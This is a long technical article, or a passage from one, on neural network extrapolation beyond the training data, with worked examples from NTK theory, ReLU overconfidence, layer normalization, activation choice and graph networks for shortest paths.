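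A network that extrapolates in straight lines can match a linear target everywhere, but only if it learns the right slope in every direction. Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for this. Suppose the inputs lie in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and the training set contains $d$ mutually perpendicular inputs and their opposites. Then a two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime learns the target $g(x) = \beta \cdot x$ exactly, at every input in $\mathbb{R}^d$.

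The lemma is easy to check for a network with one input and no biases. The kernel is $xx'$ when $x$ and $x'$ have the same sign and zero when they have opposite signs, so a correction on one side of zero has no effect on the other. If the target is $2x$, a network trained on examples at 1 and −1 learns the slope 2 on both sides and returns 2,000 at $x = 1{,}000$. A network trained only on the example at 1 learns $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is correct for every positive input but zero for every negative one. Linear regression through the origin would recover the whole line from that single example, but a ReLU network needs an example on each side of zero because its slope can change there.

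Choosing the examples so carefully is unrealistic, so Theorem 2 uses random ones instead. It requires the training support to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. Under this condition, the trained network converges in probability to the linear target as the number of examples grows, both within the support and far outside it. The condition fails if one input variable is always positive in training or never varies. It also fails for the images in which camels appear only in deserts.

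The proof divides the examples into batches of $2d$. Each batch has some chance of lying close to a set that satisfies the condition for exact recovery, and one such batch is enough. The chance that no batch does so therefore falls exponentially with the number of batches, though perhaps slowly. If each batch fails with probability 0.999, it takes about 4,600 batches to reduce the chance that all of them fail to 1%. With ten inputs ($d = 10$), that is about 92,000 examples.

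The network in the proof of Lemma 1 has no biases, whereas the proof of Theorem 1 includes them. The one-input kernel with biases shows why this matters. Trained on the line $2x$ at 1 and −1, the network returns about 120 at $x = 100$, where the true value is 200. With examples at all whole numbers from −3 to 3, its slope outside the data tends to 1.71, and adding more examples within that interval raises the slope only to about 1.72. Extending the data to the interval from −30 to 30 raises it to 1.98, because the biases then matter little compared with the inputs. So a network with biases recovers the target approximately when the data cover all directions, and the approximation improves as the data reach further from the origin.

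*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the linear extrapolation result from two-layer networks to networks of any depth. The proof is short because it leaves out the biases. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ multiplies the kernel by $t$, so $f(tv) = t\,f(v)$. The output is exactly linear along the entire ray, so no rate of convergence is involved. But the network is then linear along the ray within the data too, so it could not fit the parabola even between 0 and 3. The proof does not give the $O(1/t)$ rate for deep networks with biases.

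The same paper shows that the result depends on the architecture. Polynomial networks multiply the outputs of their layers together, and in a network of degree $N$ the kernel grows like $t^N$ along a ray. Under the conditions of the theorem by Wu and colleagues, a network with $N = 2$ recovers a purely quadratic target exactly from perpendicular examples and their opposites. With one input, examples at 1 and −1 are enough for the network to learn $x^2$ at every distance. It succeeds on the parabola because its output also grows quadratically, and for the same reason it would fail on the line $2x$.

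### Confidence far from the data

Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns the score for each class, called a logit, into a probability. The probability of class $k$ is $e^{f_k(x)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{f_r(x)}$ over all classes $r$, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits and equals $1/(1 + e^{-g})$. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

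In a ReLU classifier, each logit is piecewise linear, so from some point onwards every logit follows a straight line along a given ray. If one logit has a larger slope than all the others, the gap between it and the others grows in proportion to the distance. Suppose two logits are equal at the edge of the data, and beyond it one rises by 2 per unit of distance and the other by 1. Ten units further out the gap is 10, and the classifier is 99.995% confident, whatever the input there is. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin, provided that no two classes have logits with identical input weights in any linear region. The possible exceptions are the rare directions in which logits tie for the largest slope.

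The theorem makes no assumption about training or width, so it applies to finite networks with any weights that meet its condition. It covers convolutional and residual networks as well as MLPs. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. With a divisor of 10, the original logit gap has to reach 100 before the confidence is 99.995%. Hein and colleagues also point out that rejecting low-confidence inputs would not catch such inputs, since the classifier's confidence on them is high.

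The cause is the architecture. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance from a training input. Far from all the data, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of $K$ classes receives a probability near $1/K$. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which this holds. For example, with two classes, $\gamma = 1$, and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities lie between 49% and 51% at any input more than 2.5 from the nearest training example.

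The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because a ray leaves the box of possible images after a finite distance, possibly before the gap between the logits becomes large. Hein and colleagues therefore add noise images to the training and penalize confidence on them. This puts examples in a region that the original training set left empty.

### Layer normalization

A controller that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images might receive brighter pixels than any in its training set. If its output grows along a ray, it could set an extreme voltage. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives this example and uses the NTK to study when the output stays bounded.

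Their Theorem 3.1 concerns fully connected, infinitely wide networks whose activation scales with its input, as ReLU does. For these networks, there is a finite training set that makes the expected output, averaged over the random starting weights, unbounded over the input space. The proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, so that the growing kernel values cannot all cancel. Some training sets do not have this effect. For example, if all the targets are zero, the expected output is zero everywhere.

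Layer normalization is an operation on the list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that a layer produces. It subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\tilde z_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{s}.$$

Normalization turns both (1, 2, 3) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) into roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so it removes the overall scale. If a first layer maps a single input $x$ to $(x, 1, -x, -1)$, the first entry after normalization is $\sqrt{2}\,x/\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$. This is 1.342 at $x = 3$, 1.4141 at $x = 100$ and 1.4142 at $x = 1{,}000$. The output levels off because later layers receive nearly the same values at $x = 100$ and $x = 1{,}000$.

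In the infinitely wide network, one such operation anywhere keeps $K(x, x)$ below some constant $C$ for every input $x$. According to Theorem 3.3, the expected output after training on any finite dataset is therefore bounded over the entire input space. The published bound is $N\sqrt{CY/\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $Y$ is the largest target in absolute value, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. This formula cannot be correct as published. For a single example with target 4 and a kernel with $C = \lambda = 1$, it gives a bound of 2, but the trained network returns 4 at the training input.

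A correct bound follows from the description in terms of features. Write $K(x, x') = \psi(x) \cdot \psi(x')$, where $\psi(x)$ is the list of features of $x$, so that the output is $f(x) = \psi(x) \cdot \beta$ for some list of weights $\beta$. The length of $\psi(x)$ is $\sqrt{K(x, x)}$, which is at most $\sqrt{C}$. Since $\beta$ is the shortest list that fits the data, its squared length is $y^\top K_{\text{train}}^{-1} y$, where $y$ is the list of targets and $K_{\text{train}}$ is the kernel matrix. This is at most $NY^2/\lambda$. The size of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

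$$|f(x)| \leq Y\sqrt{\frac{NC}{\lambda}}.$$

For the single example, the bound is now exactly 4. The theorem's conclusion still holds because the right-hand side is finite and does not depend on $x$.

The bound can be very loose, because the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is small when the kernel's feature map sends some training inputs to nearly the same point. With seven examples, a largest target of 9 and $C/\lambda = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 750.

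Bounded outputs can still be wrong. On $x^2$, the error of any bounded network grows without limit, as does the error of a straight line. On the line $2x$, a network without normalization may extrapolate well, but a normalized one must eventually fail. Ziomek and colleagues make the same point and do not claim that layer normalization solves extrapolation. In a classifier, bounded logits prevent confidence from approaching 1, but logits between −5 and 5 can still differ by 10, which allows a confidence of 99.995%.

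A finite network can have a bound for a simpler reason. A normalized list of $m$ numbers always has length $\sqrt{m}$, so normalization maps the whole input space into a sphere, which is compact. If every path from input to output passes through the normalization, the later layers compute a continuous function on that sphere, so the output has a maximum. However, large enough weights can make this maximum any size. Ziomek and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.4 that fitting the data does not remove this problem, because no single bound on the output holds over all inputs and all parameter settings with the lowest possible training loss.

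The two-set construction explains why. In the example above, the first normalized entry always increases with $x$, so different inputs remain distinguishable. Later layers can then fit the training examples and still output a million for some other input. Theorem 3.3 rules this out on average, because gradient descent from random starting weights selects the solution of smallest norm.

### How far the results carry over to real networks

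Apart from the confidence theorem, these proofs concern infinitely wide networks. For a finite network, the kernel formula is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the input. Ziomek and colleagues extend the limit to inputs of any size, but they let the required width grow with the input. Their argument provides a wide enough network for each input, but not one finite width that works at every distance. Similarly, in the universal approximation theorem, a larger region may need a larger network.

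The formula also describes an average over starting weights. A single trained network's output is this average plus a random term that is zero at the training points but not elsewhere, and in a ReLU network without normalization this term can grow with distance. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have different slopes outside it. A bound on the expected output does not by itself bound each network's output, since outputs of 1,000 and −1,000 average to zero.

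The choice of loss matters too. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) reports that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant under a broader class of losses for any fixed training time, but that the proof for unlimited time covers squared loss. The theorems about extrapolation assume training to convergence. Classifiers generally train with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the logits of correct classes grow, so a network that can separate its training data completely has no finite solution to converge to. The theory also assumes infinitesimal training steps, while steps in practice are larger.

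A more basic limitation is that a constant kernel excludes feature learning, in which a network reorganizes its internal representations during training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) regards feature learning as characteristic of what practical deep networks can do, and therefore calls the NTK conceptually limited. The kernel can also predict the wrong slope even when it gets the general shape right. In toy experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, ordinary networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data. For the parabola, this would mean a slope of 5 or 6 beyond $x = 3$, whereas the kernel formula gives 3.3. Ziomek and colleagues also cite experiments with very many inputs in which outputs drifted towards a constant instead.

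Some recent work relaxes parts of these assumptions. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to activations such as GELU, which scales with its input only when the input is large, and to many other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. They keep the infinite width. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) instead lets the kernel change and adds up its effects along the path that training takes. For squared error and very small steps, the output after training time $T$ is

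$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \int_0^T \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_t(x, x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big)\,dt,$$

where $f_t$ and $K_t$ are the network's output and kernel at time $t$. This holds at any width, but it requires knowing the kernel throughout training, so it does not by itself yield a slope or a bound.

It does suggest that extrapolation should fail where the gradient at a new input points in directions that the gradients at the training inputs don't cover, because the kernel values are then small and training barely corrects the output. In the paper's experiment with images of digits, training separated the gradients of the digits the network had seen into distinct groups, while those of the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together.

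## Experiments on functions whose true values are known

The theorems about extrapolation mostly concern infinitely wide networks trained in infinitesimal steps. To test how ordinary networks extrapolate, experimenters can train them on a function with a known formula, which gives the correct output at any distance from the training data.

### Straight lines just outside the data

Xu and colleagues trained ReLU MLPs on random quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and sums of absolute values (the L1 norm), with one, two or eight inputs. In one version, each training input lay between −1 and 1 or between −0.5 and 0.5, and test inputs extended to ±2, ±5 or ±10. The networks had one or three hidden layers of 64 to 512 neurons and trained on 20,000 examples. The researchers also varied the starting weights, learning rate and batch size, so one unlucky choice could not explain a consistent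 failure.

The networks generally matched their targets inside the training range. Outside it, they failed on the quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated the L1 norm accurately in some settings but not in others. In a separate experiment with linear targets, errors were small across many settings.

These comparisons use the mean absolute percentage error, which divides the size of each error by the size of the true value and averages the results over the test inputs. A network that returned zero everywhere would score 100%, and a straight-line prediction of a parabola approaches the same score far from the training data. The cosine targets pass through zero, and near those points even a small error is a very large percentage. The test ranges also include the training range, which makes the networks look better at extrapolation than they are. For example, with one input, training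 data from −1 to 1 and a test range from −2 to 2, half of the test inputs are inside the training range.

To see what shape the failures took, Xu and colleagues drew 5,000 random directions for each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. Along each direction, they recorded the network's output at about 100 evenly spaced points, from the edge of the data to ten times the data's range beyond it. They then fitted a straight line to these outputs and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for. They write in their main text that $R^2$ always exceeded 0.99, but in an appendix they write that it did so in more than 96% of cases.

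Over the same stretch, a straight line fitted to the exact parabola $x^2$ would have an $R^2$ of about 0.955, and one fitted to the exact square root about 0.98. Both values are below the threshold of 0.99, so the measurements show that the networks did not follow these targets. However, a gently bending output could still pass the threshold. Plots of individual networks with one and two inputs give stronger evidence that outputs straighten almost at once.

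For the linear targets, Xu and colleagues also removed some directions from the training data. The networks had up to 32 inputs, each within −10 to 10 in training and within −50 to 50 in testing. The networks extrapolated well when the training data surrounded the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or always negative in training, or when the first input was always 0.1.

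Keeping one of 32 inputs positive removes half of all directions from the origin, and keeping all 32 positive leaves about one in four billion. If an input is fixed at 0.1, the examples contain no information about how the output depends on it, as with the pixel that is black in every training image.

Xu and colleagues also tested their lemma that an infinitely wide network recovers a linear target exactly from a few perpendicular examples and their opposites. They computed the kernel's predictions for 100 such training sets and found no error beyond rounding. Finite networks trained on the same examples had errors, but they extrapolated accurately when trained on thousands of varied examples. The theory therefore predicted when finite networks would succeed, but not how many examples they would need.

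### The same parabola with three activations

In their preprint, Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on $x^2$ from −3 to 3. Each had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and only the activation function differed. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly inside the interval but diverged from it just outside.

Beyond $x = 3$, the ReLU network kept roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data. Its output was therefore close to the tangent $6x - 9$, as was the output of the hand-built network with many pieces.

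The second network used the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which levels off at 0 and 1. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, rather than near 9, the last value in the data, because many neurons were still changing at the edge of the interval. Far to the right, every neuron with a positive input weight outputs 1 and every neuron with a negative one outputs 0, so the network's output is the final bias plus the output weights of the first group. Far to the left, it is the final bias plus the output weights of the second group. Training does not require either sum to be near 9 or the two sums to be equal.

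Rocha and colleagues describe the sigmoid network's error as bounded, but only its output is bounded. At $x = 200$ the true value is 40,000, and the network's error is nearly that large. Far enough out, a network whose output levels off has a larger error on the parabola than one whose output keeps rising in a straight line.

The third activation was GELU, which is common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. GELU is $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The GELU network grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU neuron with a positive input weight grows only on the right. Like a ReLU neuron, it is nearly zero far to the left and nearly a rising straight line far to the right.

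The inference fails because input weights can be negative. A neuron that computes $a \cdot \mathrm{GELU}(wx + b)$ with $w > 0$ adds a slope of $aw$ far to the right and nothing far to the left. With $w < 0$ it adds nothing on the right and a slope of $aw$ on the left. The simplest example is a pair of neurons with input weights 1 and −1, whose sum is

$$x\Phi(x) - x\Phi(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt{2}),$$

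where erf is the error function, which tends to −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The sum therefore approaches $|x|$ on both sides, although each neuron grows on only one.

In the trained network, 34 neurons had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Adding up $aw$ within each group gives slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, which agree with the slopes that Rocha and colleagues measured at $x = 200$ and $x = -200$. At those points the network output about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both is 40,000.

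They repeated the experiment with networks of 4 to 128 neurons and three random starts for each width. Of the 15 networks, 14 had input weights of both signs and grew on both sides. The exception ended training with only positive input weights, so it levelled off on the left. It also fitted the data comparatively badly, which makes sense because it's hard to build a symmetric curve from neurons whose input weights all have the same sign.

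Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was the closest of the three to the parabola. A test that stopped at 6 would therefore rank GELU first but would not show that its output eventually becomes a straight line.

Adding more examples from the same interval helps only to a limited extent. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden neurons on 5, 10, 25 and 150 points from −3 to 3. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the improvement came mostly from better placement of the breakpoints. With a fixed number of straight pieces, the uniform error also cannot fall below a certain limit. In 24 further training runs, the networks' errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times that limit. Training therefore fell short of the best available network even within the range of the data, though by much less than it did outside that range.

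### Layer normalization on curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues compared ReLU networks with and without layer normalization on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each result is an average over five random starts. Networks without normalization extrapolated in straight lines. With normalization before the first hidden layer, the last, or both, the output soon levelled off outside the training data, and the position made little difference. Levelling off limits the error on the sine wave but increases it on the straight line.

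Ziomek and colleagues then used a dataset of 45,730 proteins. The networks had to use nine physical and chemical measurements to predict how much two arrangements of a protein's atoms differ. The researchers trained them on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on the other 10% and on all the larger proteins. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the test average.

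| Method | $R^2$ on smaller proteins | $R^2$ on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalization before the first hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalization before the second hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On the smaller proteins, the methods performed about equally. On the larger ones, normalization reduced the squared error by more than a quarter compared with the ordinary network, which made more extreme predictions. Ziomek and colleagues attribute the gain to bounded outputs. Boundedness can't be the whole explanation, because XGBoost's outputs are also bounded (each decision tree returns a constant beyond its last split) and it had the lowest score.

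In a third experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. The dataset, UTKFace, contains over 20,000 images with ethnicity labels. They trained on images labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested on new images from those groups and on images labelled Others. An existing image network with fixed weights turned each photograph into a list of features, and they trained only the layers after it. With normalization before the first of these layers, $R^2$ was 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the held-out group. With normalization before both, it was 0.66 and 0.42. The network without normalization did about as well on the familiar groups but worst on the held-out one.

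The face experiment tests extrapolation less directly than the protein experiment. The larger proteins have a greater surface area than any training example, while faces from the held-out group may have features well within the range of the training images. The theory about outputs far from the data may therefore explain little of the result.

### Activations that match the target

Neither a straight line nor a plateau can continue a periodic function. Liu Ziyin, Tilman Hartwig and Masahito Ueda made this point in 2020 in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*. They proposed an activation called Snake, $x + \sin^2(ax)/a$, which is a rising line with a ripple. If two Snake neurons receive $z$ and $-z$, the straight parts cancel in the sum, which leaves

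$$\frac{2\sin^2(az)}{a} = \frac{1 - \cos(2az)}{a}.$$

A network with Snake activations can therefore build cosines of any frequency and add them into a Fourier sum, which can approximate any continuous periodic function on the whole line. ReLU networks cannot do this. Later audio networks used Snake, including BigVGAN (2022), which generates sound waveforms. Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber had already experimented with activations based on sines and cosines in 1987.

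Even when a good Snake network exists, training may not find it. Xu and colleagues examined whether training finds good networks with three other activations. They tested each activation on target functions of the same kind, and two of them also on a target of a different kind.

| Activation | Target | Training range | Test range | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Sums of sines | −20π to 20π | −40π to 40π | Often good, but unreliable with many inputs |
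| Sine | Linear | −5 to 5 | −20 to 20 | Poor |
| Squaring | Quadratic | −4 to 4 | −20 to 20 | Good with one hidden layer, poor with three |
| Squaring | L1 norm | −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 | Poor |
| Tanh | Sums of tanh | −4 to 4 | −20 to 20 | Often good, but sensitive to training settings |

The results for squaring show why a matching activation is not enough. One hidden layer of squaring neurons can only compute quadratics, so a network that fits a quadratic target on enough points must equal it everywhere. Three such layers can compute polynomials of degree eight. If training leaves a tiny term such as $0.000001x^8$, it adds less than 0.07 at the edge of the data, where $x = 4$. At $x = 20$ it adds 25,600, while $x^2$ is only 400. The deeper network can still represent the correct function, but it can also represent many others that are nearly equal to it between −4 and 4.

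For tanh, Xu and colleagues report that the training range has to be wide enough. For example, $\tanh(0.1x)$ is so nearly straight between −4 and 4 that a line fits it to within 0.006. At $x = 20$, that line gives about 1.9, but the true value is 0.96. The network can represent the plateau exactly, but the training examples contain almost no evidence of it. Sines of many inputs may be difficult for a similar reason, since Xu and colleagues suggest that more inputs require a larger training range to determine the function.

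### Representability and observability

A ReLU network with two hidden neurons can compute the nonlinear function $|x|$ exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Rocha and colleagues use this function to introduce two conditions for extrapolation without limit. Representability requires that the architecture can express the target exactly. Observability requires that the training data determine which of the functions the architecture can express is the target. For a ReLU network, they take observability to mean that every bend in the target lies inside the training range, so that the data include part of each outermost straight piece.

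The parabola fails the first condition because a ReLU network has only straight pieces. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets that condition because it also consists of straight pieces, but it fails the second if the data cover only three teeth, since the location of the other bends is then unknown. The function $|x|$ meets both conditions when the examples run from −1 to 1, and Rocha and colleagues state that a trained ReLU network then extrapolates with essentially zero error.

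The plots by Xu and colleagues are less encouraging because, for both $|x|$ and $|x_1| + |x_2|$, they show one network that extrapolates correctly and another, trained with different settings, that does not. Even when the training data include the bend, another hinge at the edge of the data could give the network any slope outside it, as with the parabola. To rule this out, training also has to favour functions without extra bends. Even then, the outer slope has to be accurate, because a slope of 1.01 instead of 1 causes an error of about 0.01 at the edge of the data and about 1 at $x = 100$.

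So a third requirement is that the inductive bias favours the right function, or one close to it, among those that fit the training data. Squaring networks with one hidden layer barely need this bias because so few functions fit, but a wide ReLU network relies heavily on it.

Rocha and colleagues make the much broader claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their evidence is that networks fail on parabolas but succeed on lines and absolute values. They argue that too little data, poor optimization or insufficient size should instead cause failures on all kinds of targets.

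The strength of this claim depends on what counts as generalizing. If it means being exactly right at any distance, a network that computes the wrong function must fail somewhere, so the claim is close to true by definition. If it means being accurate enough for some purpose, the claim has counterexamples. The line $6x - 9$ has the wrong form, but it differs from $x^2$ by only 0.01 at $x = 3.1$, which may satisfy someone who needs an estimate slightly outside the data. Rocha and colleagues themselves note that a network with a plateau can stay close to a target that also levels off, without having learned anything about the region.

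### Shortest paths and graph networks

Some tasks that look far harder than a parabola satisfy these conditions once the architecture takes over the nonlinear part. One of them is finding the shortest route through a road map. A graph represents the map as nodes joined by edges, and each edge has a weight, such as the length of a road. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance of every node from a starting node by repeating the update

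$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big],$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$, $w(v,u)$ is the weight of the edge between them, and $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to $u$ using at most $k$ edges. (Counting $u$ as its own neighbour at distance 0 lets it keep a distance it has already found.)

Suppose node $u$ has two neighbours, A and B. A is at distance 3 from the start and its road to $u$ has length 4, while B is at distance 5 and its road has length 1. The route through A has length $3 + 4 = 7$ and the route through B has length $5 + 1 = 6$, so the update sets the distance of $u$ to 6. If every road were twice as long, the two sums would be 14 and 12, and the result would be 12. The update always consists of additions followed by a minimum.

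A graph neural network has a similar form. Each node holds a list of numbers, and at every step an MLP computes a message from each neighbour. The network then combines the messages, usually by adding them up. If it takes their minimum instead, the step becomes

$$h_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(h_{k-1}(u),\,h_{k-1}(v),\,w(v,u)\big).$$

To reproduce Bellman–Ford, the MLP only has to learn to add $h_{k-1}(v)$ and $w(v,u)$, which is a linear function. ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions when the training data are varied enough. The minimum has no adjustable parameters, so it works for numbers of any size.

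A network that adds up its messages has to produce the minimum in some other way. One option uses exponentials and a logarithm:

$$\min(a, b) \approx -\frac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right).$$

With $p = 5$, the values 7 and 6 give about 5.999. MLPs can approximate the exponential and the logarithm over the range of the training data, but both functions are curved, so the approximation fails outside that range. It gets worse on larger graphs, because a node with twice as many neighbours receives twice as many terms in its sum.

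Xu and colleagues trained networks that take minima and networks that use sums on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in one test the weights went up to 10. Only the networks that took minima extrapolated well, although the choice mattered much less on graphs like the training ones. Every shortest path had at most three edges, and the networks performed three steps, so the experiment covers larger graphs and larger weights but not paths that need more steps than in training.

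Errors also depended on how many edges the training graphs had. They were high when the graphs had very few edges or very many, and lowest in between. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks trained on either extreme learn a shortcut. For instance, in a single chain of nodes, only one route connects any two nodes, so a network can fit the data without learning to compare routes.

A simpler task is to find the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. If all nodes carry the same number, adding up the numbers of a node's neighbours counts them, and the only nonlinear step is taking the maximum over all nodes. Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide graph network with this maximum built in learns the task exactly, provided that the training graphs vary enough in four quantities derived from their largest and smallest neighbour counts. Training only on cycles fails this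 condition, because every node in a cycle has two neighbours and a network can fit all the examples by always returning 2.

Networks with a built-in maximum were trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs of 50 to 100. They extrapolated well after training on trees or varied random graphs, and worse after training on cycles. They also extrapolated well after training on complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other. Complete graphs do not satisfy the theorem's condition, because all their nodes have the same number of neighbours and two of the four quantities repeat the others. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

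Xu and colleagues' general hypothesis, which they call linear algorithmic alignment, is that a network can extrapolate well if its architecture or inputs supply the nonlinear steps of a task, so that the MLPs inside it only have to learn linear ones. They prove it only for the task of finding the largest neighbour count. The hypothesis also fits older work on arithmetic, in which designers built logarithms and exponentials into networks. Since $\log(xy) = \log x + \log y$, a network that receives logarithms can multiply by adding.

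### Changing the inputs of a physics problem

The nonlinear step can also be part of the input, as in an experiment with several bodies that attract each other by gravity. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict each body's velocity a moment later from the masses, positions and velocities of all the bodies. If body $u$ has velocity $v_u$ and position $x_u$, its next velocity is approximately

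$$v_u + C\,dt\sum_{j \neq u} \frac{m_j\,(x_j - x_u)}{\lVert x_j - x_u\rVert^3},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $dt$ is the time step, $m_j$ is the mass of body $j$, and the double bars denote distance. With masses and positions as inputs, the MLPs have to learn multiplication and division by the cube of a distance. These networks did not extrapolate well to new masses or distances.

Xu and colleagues then calculated each fraction in the sum themselves and attached it to the edge between the two bodies. This adds no information, since the masses and positions already determine the fraction, but it makes the rest of the task linear. The network only has to add up the fractions, multiply by a constant and add the old velocity. With these inputs, the networks extrapolated better to distances outside the training range and to masses twice as large.

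The new inputs help in two ways. First, the size of each fraction is $m/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between the bodies, so doubling the mass moves the input along a straight line, and the network can extrapolate along it. At a distance of 3 metres, for example, a mass of 9 kilograms gives 1 and a mass of 18 kilograms gives 2. Second, different masses can give the same input at different distances. An 18-kilogram body 6 metres away gives 0.5, as does a 4.5-kilogram body 3 metres away. Even when a mass is outside the training range, the input may therefore be within it, and the network then does not have to extrapolate.

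### Whether the designer supplied the answer

The minimum in the shortest-path network comes from the Bellman–Ford algorithm, and the fractions in the physics experiment come from the law of gravitation. In both cases, someone already knew the nonlinear part of the answer and built it in. Rocha and colleagues argue that all current remedies for poor extrapolation work only where a person has put the right structure into the architecture, and that larger networks and more data will not remove this dependence. Xu and colleagues concede that finding the right nonlinearity often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over models.

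The objection is right that the nonlinear steps were built in, but the networks did learn something. In the shortest-path task, the training examples give only the length of the whole route, with no intermediate sums. From these totals the network had to learn to add a road's length to the distance so far. The built-in operation is also less specific than a full solution. A designer may know that a task involves choosing the best of several options without knowing how to score them.

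The structure doesn't have to come from a person who knows the answer, either. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network could acquire suitable features by training on unlabelled data from a wider range, and a search could try many architectures automatically. But such a search needs a way to recognize the right architecture. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues chose the best version of each network during training by using validation data with the same distribution as the training data. On such data, networks that took sums did almost as well as networks that took minima, so validation error would do little to identify the ones that extrapolate.

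Assuming a form for the rule can also show how much the training data determine. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. They report that once a model has recovered the exact rule, the training data determine the answer for 56.3% of the distant test inputs. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident but wrong predictions on those inputs, and methods that estimate uncertainty from distance to the data rated them as the most uncertain. But a model can identify these inputs only by assuming a form for the rule, so its confidence is misplaced if that form is wrong.

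Holding back the outermost examples would make a search more informative. Someone with data on $x^2$ from −3 to 3 could train networks on −2 to 2 and compare them on the rest. A squaring network would then beat a ReLU network, and it would also be right at $x = 100$. But if the target stays at 9 beyond $x = 3$, the same test would still favor the squaring network, which returns 10,000 at $x = 100$ instead of 9.

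## Measurements on image and text networks

When a network has one input, a plot shows where the training data end and what the network does beyond them. But an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a language model may read thousands of words at once. Researchers disagree about what counts as outside the training data for such inputs, and the outputs they measure there often look nothing like a straight line.

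### Two meanings of "outside the data"

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as prediction at an input outside the convex hull of the training examples, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had done earlier. Xu and colleagues instead define it as prediction outside the training support.

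The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose the training inputs can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the training set consists of 1,000 evenly spaced points on it. Their convex hull is a polygon with 1,000 corners. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbouring corners, lies about 0.000005 outside the polygon. A prediction there is extrapolation by the hull definition, although the point is in the support and has close neighbours on both sides. The centre of the circle is inside the polygon, but every possible training input is at distance 1 from it. A prediction at the centre is therefore interpolation by the hull definition and extrapolation by the support definition. The support definition is more useful here because the training examples closely constrain the output of a network of limited steepness at the new point but not at the centre.

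In many dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the hull, because most of a region's volume lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional ball. When $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, which is about 11 trillion for $d = 100$.

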